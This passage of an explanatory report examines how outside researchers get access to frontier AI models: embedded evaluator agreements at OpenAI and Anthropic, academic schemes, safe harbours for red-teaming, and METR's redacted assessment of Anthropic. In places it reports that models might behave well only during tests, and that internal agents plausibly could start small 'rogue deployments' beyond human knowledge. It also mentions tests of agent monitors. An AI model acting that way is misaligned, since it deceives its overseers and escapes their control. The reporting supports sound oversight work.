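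The team supported its findings with other methods and released its training code and finished tools for several open-weight models. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they can't check what it revealed about Claude without Claude's activations. Even an outside team with access to Anthropic's current models would have trouble repeating all the measurements, because Anthropic had retired one of the three models used to test the method, Claude Haiku 3.5, in February, before the paper came out.

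Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that a model able to recognise tests might behave well during them and differently afterwards. This would make behavioural tests weaker evidence of safety, so Apollo argues that outside evaluators need white-box access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo goes further and asks for access equivalent to an employee's, partly because some failures happen during development, before there is a finished model to test. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument can be judged on its merits.

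*Model access for third-parties* (2026) makes a broader case for "model access parity". The post is mostly about outsiders using the best models to do research, and its author expects public models to lag three to six months behind internal ones. A commenter extends the argument to research on the models themselves, where access to fine-tuning, internals and prefilling matters much more. The commenter expects AI companies to rely less over time on trusting their own employees and to build interfaces that stay safe even when a user is hostile. Companies could then open the same interfaces to outsiders more easily. The commenter thinks the actual risk needn't rise much if there were one outsider for every five employees with access.

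That estimate assumes an outsider is about as hard to bribe or hack as an employee. Developers have good reasons to doubt this, since they choose their employees' computers, monitor how those computers are used and can dismiss employees who break the rules. Issuing company laptops to outsiders would narrow the difference, but then only the few people a company is willing to equip would have access.

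The possible losses are large. A thief with the weights could remove a model's safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. A rival that learned how a model works could save years of research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, identifies the weights of finished models as attackers' most likely immediate target. It recommends that even employees get access only when and for as long as they need it.

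"The same access as staff" is therefore ambiguous, because many employees may not be able to see a model's internals. A team that wants to check Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' findings needs the access that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had, which includes activations but need not include a copy of the weights. This is less than full parity, and measurements computed on the server might provide much of it.

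### What developers have offered

OpenAI has made one offer that comes close. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own platform to "analyze model internals". The terms don't specify activations or gradients, though such an analysis would normally require at least activations.

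Goodfire's main task is to help monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. Its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* also bears on Goodfire's independence, though Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

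The other agreements emphasise different kinds of access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will give the team selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, will study reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will use checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest such run so far.

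In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce sets out the terms of its staff's six-week visit to OpenAI, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the visiting staff and supplies the devices they use on site. They can study a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not yet settled.

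OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

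Anthropic's arrangement with METR is broader. InternetUA (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The reported terms do not mention access to activations or gradients, and Anthropic can require METR to remove details of model architecture from its reports.

These agreements give named organisations access for particular assessments. A university group that wanted to check one of Goodfire's findings on the same OpenAI model would have to negotiate its own agreement.

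## What access agreements let researchers do and publish

A university group without such an agreement can still apply for free or subsidised use of a company's models. But the biggest academic offers of 2026 provide AI as a tool for scientific work and do little for people who want to study the models themselves.

### Free access for academics

OpenAI made the largest offer in July, when *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced free access for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 that summer. Applicants had to prove their affiliation and describe their research. Successful applicants could each invite four colleagues, who counted towards the total, so 100,000 accounts might cover only 20,000 research teams. The free access would run through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

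The next round opened on 23 November and was less generous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists its terms. Earlier awards keep their original terms.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Researchers at selected universities with a high level of research activity | Faculty and postdocs in seven fields who had published in the past three years |
| Accounts per award | Up to five, all at one institution | Up to three, at one or more academic institutions |
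| Length | Through 2027 | Up to 12 months |
| Product | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, with the GPT-5.6 models | ChatGPT Plus, with models that may vary |
| Activations and gradients | None | None |
| Rules on publishing results | None stated | None stated |

The seven eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. A political scientist who labels texts with a language model would probably not qualify. A computer scientist who studies language models might qualify, but would receive a chat product that doesn't let users choose a dated model version or see token probabilities. OpenAI doesn't promise to keep any model available for the length of an award, so two teams in the same scheme could run the same prompts a few months apart on different models.

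The program's suggested uses include literature reviews, protein modelling and grant applications. For a biologist who uses ChatGPT to write analysis code, a change of model is usually harmless, because others can check and rerun the code without ChatGPT. The program also offers training and help from specialists. OpenAI says it may study how participants use ChatGPT and will publish any findings only in aggregate.

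Google's offer has a similar purpose. Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026) reported on 14 October that up to 200 European scientists would get direct access to Google's best models and share $3 million in computing credits, an average of $15,000 each if all places are filled. They can also use specialised tools such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. Reuters mentions no access to the internals of Google's language models and no terms on duration, model versions or publication.

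Two other schemes are more useful for studying models. OpenAI's older Researcher Access Program provides API credits for qualifying projects, according to R&D World, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program does the same for research on AI safety and alignment. Through an API, a researcher can send thousands of prompts to a dated version of a model and record the settings. A team without credits can pay for the same queries, so others can check the work even if the company doesn't fund them. But credits don't keep a model available for longer or give access to its activations, and OpenAI's researchers-only access to Codex in 2023 ended after less than a year.

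### Usage rules and safe harbours

These schemes don't usually require a company's approval before publication, but a company's rules on how researchers may use the model can still affect what they publish. Someone who tests whether a model will help with a crime has to send it requests that look like a criminal's. Companies' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer a model, and the systems that enforce those terms can't easily identify researchers.

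Around the turn of 2024, Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills. Southen opened new accounts to continue, and Midjourney banned those too. Such bans especially affect critical research, because studying a model's failures is more likely to break the rules than studying its successes. Researchers who depend on an account for other projects may avoid studying failures altogether.

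The problem is worse for a team that wants to repeat the work. The original researchers may have had permission to run forbidden prompts, or the company may not have noticed them. The second team has to send the same prompts, but the first team's permission doesn't extend to the second, and the company may have since learned to detect those prompts.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its policy on reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Because bad actors would claim to be researchers, the paper suggests that companies let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent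 appeal.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though its exact scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt.

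Legal protection is easier for a company to offer, since it rarely wants to sue academics. Technical protection, which keeps a researcher's account open, matters more for repeating a study, because a researcher without an account can't run the experiment even if they are safe from a lawsuit. Even under a full safe harbour, the company could still retire the model or add a filter that blocks the prompts.

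### What embedded evaluators have agreed to

Embedded evaluators see far more than API customers do, and in return they accept limits on what they publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't release everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

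Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (also noted in Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and Accenture, which also evaluate Anthropic's work, have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. At OpenAI, all four outside organisations can publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

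The agreements with the most detailed public terms compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its use of them | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
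| What the evaluator can say about the gaps | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research has an extra restriction on publishing what it learns from OpenAI employees. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report when no document supports it.

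Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, so its public report will cover only released models. Outsiders can query those models themselves, but they won't have the private tests and unedited reasoning that Transluce saw. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. Committee members can read the evidence and question the company about it, which is useful oversight, but they won't rerun the analysis.

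In its study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a further test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's AI agents. In an earlier three-week exercise, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

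Payment is a common source of bias in audits. Transluce and its staff are not taking money from OpenAI, which will pay only for computing, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November, but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example so far of what an outside evaluator can learn and publish. The assessment, dated 5 November 2026, estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

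METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also saw employee surveys and test scores for released and unreleased models. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in mid-October, so it is not a clean test of that arrangement.

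Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

One part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. The estimates below show how much the result depends on the method. The last column expresses each estimate as the number of months it would have taken, at the earlier pace, to make the progress Anthropic would now make in a year.

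| Analysis | Rate compared with earlier period | Earlier progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 13 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 times | 35 months |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 months |

The main analysis has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

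METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it by October. If the rate has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Personal speed also differs from the company's rate of progress, since a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for computing time.

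Inside access during the assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

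### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check most of this themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR did not have to remove its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence, including what it could not discuss.

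Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's policy on scaling its models safely, defended the decision on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster.

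The argument is reasonable for a successful training method, which a rival could copy. It is harder to judge for an intermediate measure of progress, and outsiders can't judge it for each item because they can't see the items. METR did not endorse the reasoning, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew this subject from the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the withdrawal, so readers know that the question remains open.

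### The earlier report on four companies

Earlier in the year, METR had worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

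All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

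Except where the report noted otherwise, METR had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. By that measure, its readers were better off than readers of the November assessment. But the earlier agreement hid other things:

- Any company could have left the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers would never have known it had taken part.
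- METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some interesting supporting details without saying so.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR disclosed all of this itself and said it stood by its conclusions. It said it made some of the choices because it needed good working relationships with the companies. Readers had less of the evidence in November, but they had a better description of what was missing.

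Outsiders cannot repeat the central work of either report. METR ran some of the tests in the four-company report on public models, and other teams may be able to rerun those while the models remain available. To rerun the tests on internal models, they would need access to models that the companies had not released.

### What readers can learn from a verdict

A verdict can still be informative when the evidence is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled. An evaluator would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. After reading that the rate has doubled, the reader should think the probability is

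(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The reader learns a lot from one sentence here because the 80% and 20% figures describe a fairly reliable evaluator. With 60% and 40%, the answer would be only 0.60. Readers can't find errors in evidence they haven't seen, so they have to estimate these figures from the evaluator's record, methods and possible conflicts of interest.

A second evaluator who reached the same verdict with separate sources of error would raise the probability from 0.80 to

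0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

A second evaluator's verdict would add much less if both evaluators relied on the same faulty figures from the company. An agreement that brings in another evaluator is therefore most valuable if that evaluator can work from the original records instead of tables the company has prepared.

Under the National Academies' definition, reproducing the assessment would require the same data. Outsiders could try a replication by fitting a trend to public test scores for the models Anthropic has released. But their data would not include the newer unreleased models, which made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a single jump. If the outsiders found a rate of 1.3, they could not tell whether METR had made a mistake, whether the missing models explained the difference, or whether they and METR had weighted the evidence differently.

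Another evaluator could try to reproduce METR's work if Anthropic gave them access and kept the records. They could use METR's table to identify which evidence to request. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the redacted material now and release the material once it has lost its commercial value. Readers could then check METR's reasoning with some assurance that nobody had changed the evidence since the commitment was published.

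An evaluator can sometimes find faults without secret evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the report did not show this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had supported its case with a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the small sample and the wording. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Readers can judge whether these objections are fair, which they can't do where METR's November conclusions depend on redacted evidence.

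### The dispute over METR's independence

If readers have to rely on METR's judgement, its independence matters more than it would for an ordinary scientific paper. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

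The charge that METR is close to AI companies rests partly on its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside under such rules.

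In its October statement, Anthropic described independence more narrowly, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than many auditors do. Companies ordinarily pay their own auditors, but METR took no payment from Anthropic and raised about $71 million in funding commitments from February to August 2026. This doesn't answer Gyges's point about friendships. In another example, a member of the November assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

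METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are better evidence of independence than its disclosures. Besides the criticism of the staff survey, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) challenged the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These criticisms show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but readers can't tell from them how many others it softened or left out. METR has admitted to some restraint of that kind in the four-company report.

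Anthropic has since given access to six people from METR, more than twice the number of full-time equivalent staff who worked on the assessment. Six people is still very few for a company of Anthropic's size, but enough for a narrow question.

Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. A bank supervisor can demand records by law, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and it acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. When Anthropic dropped the check on computing power, METR could report the decision but not reverse it.
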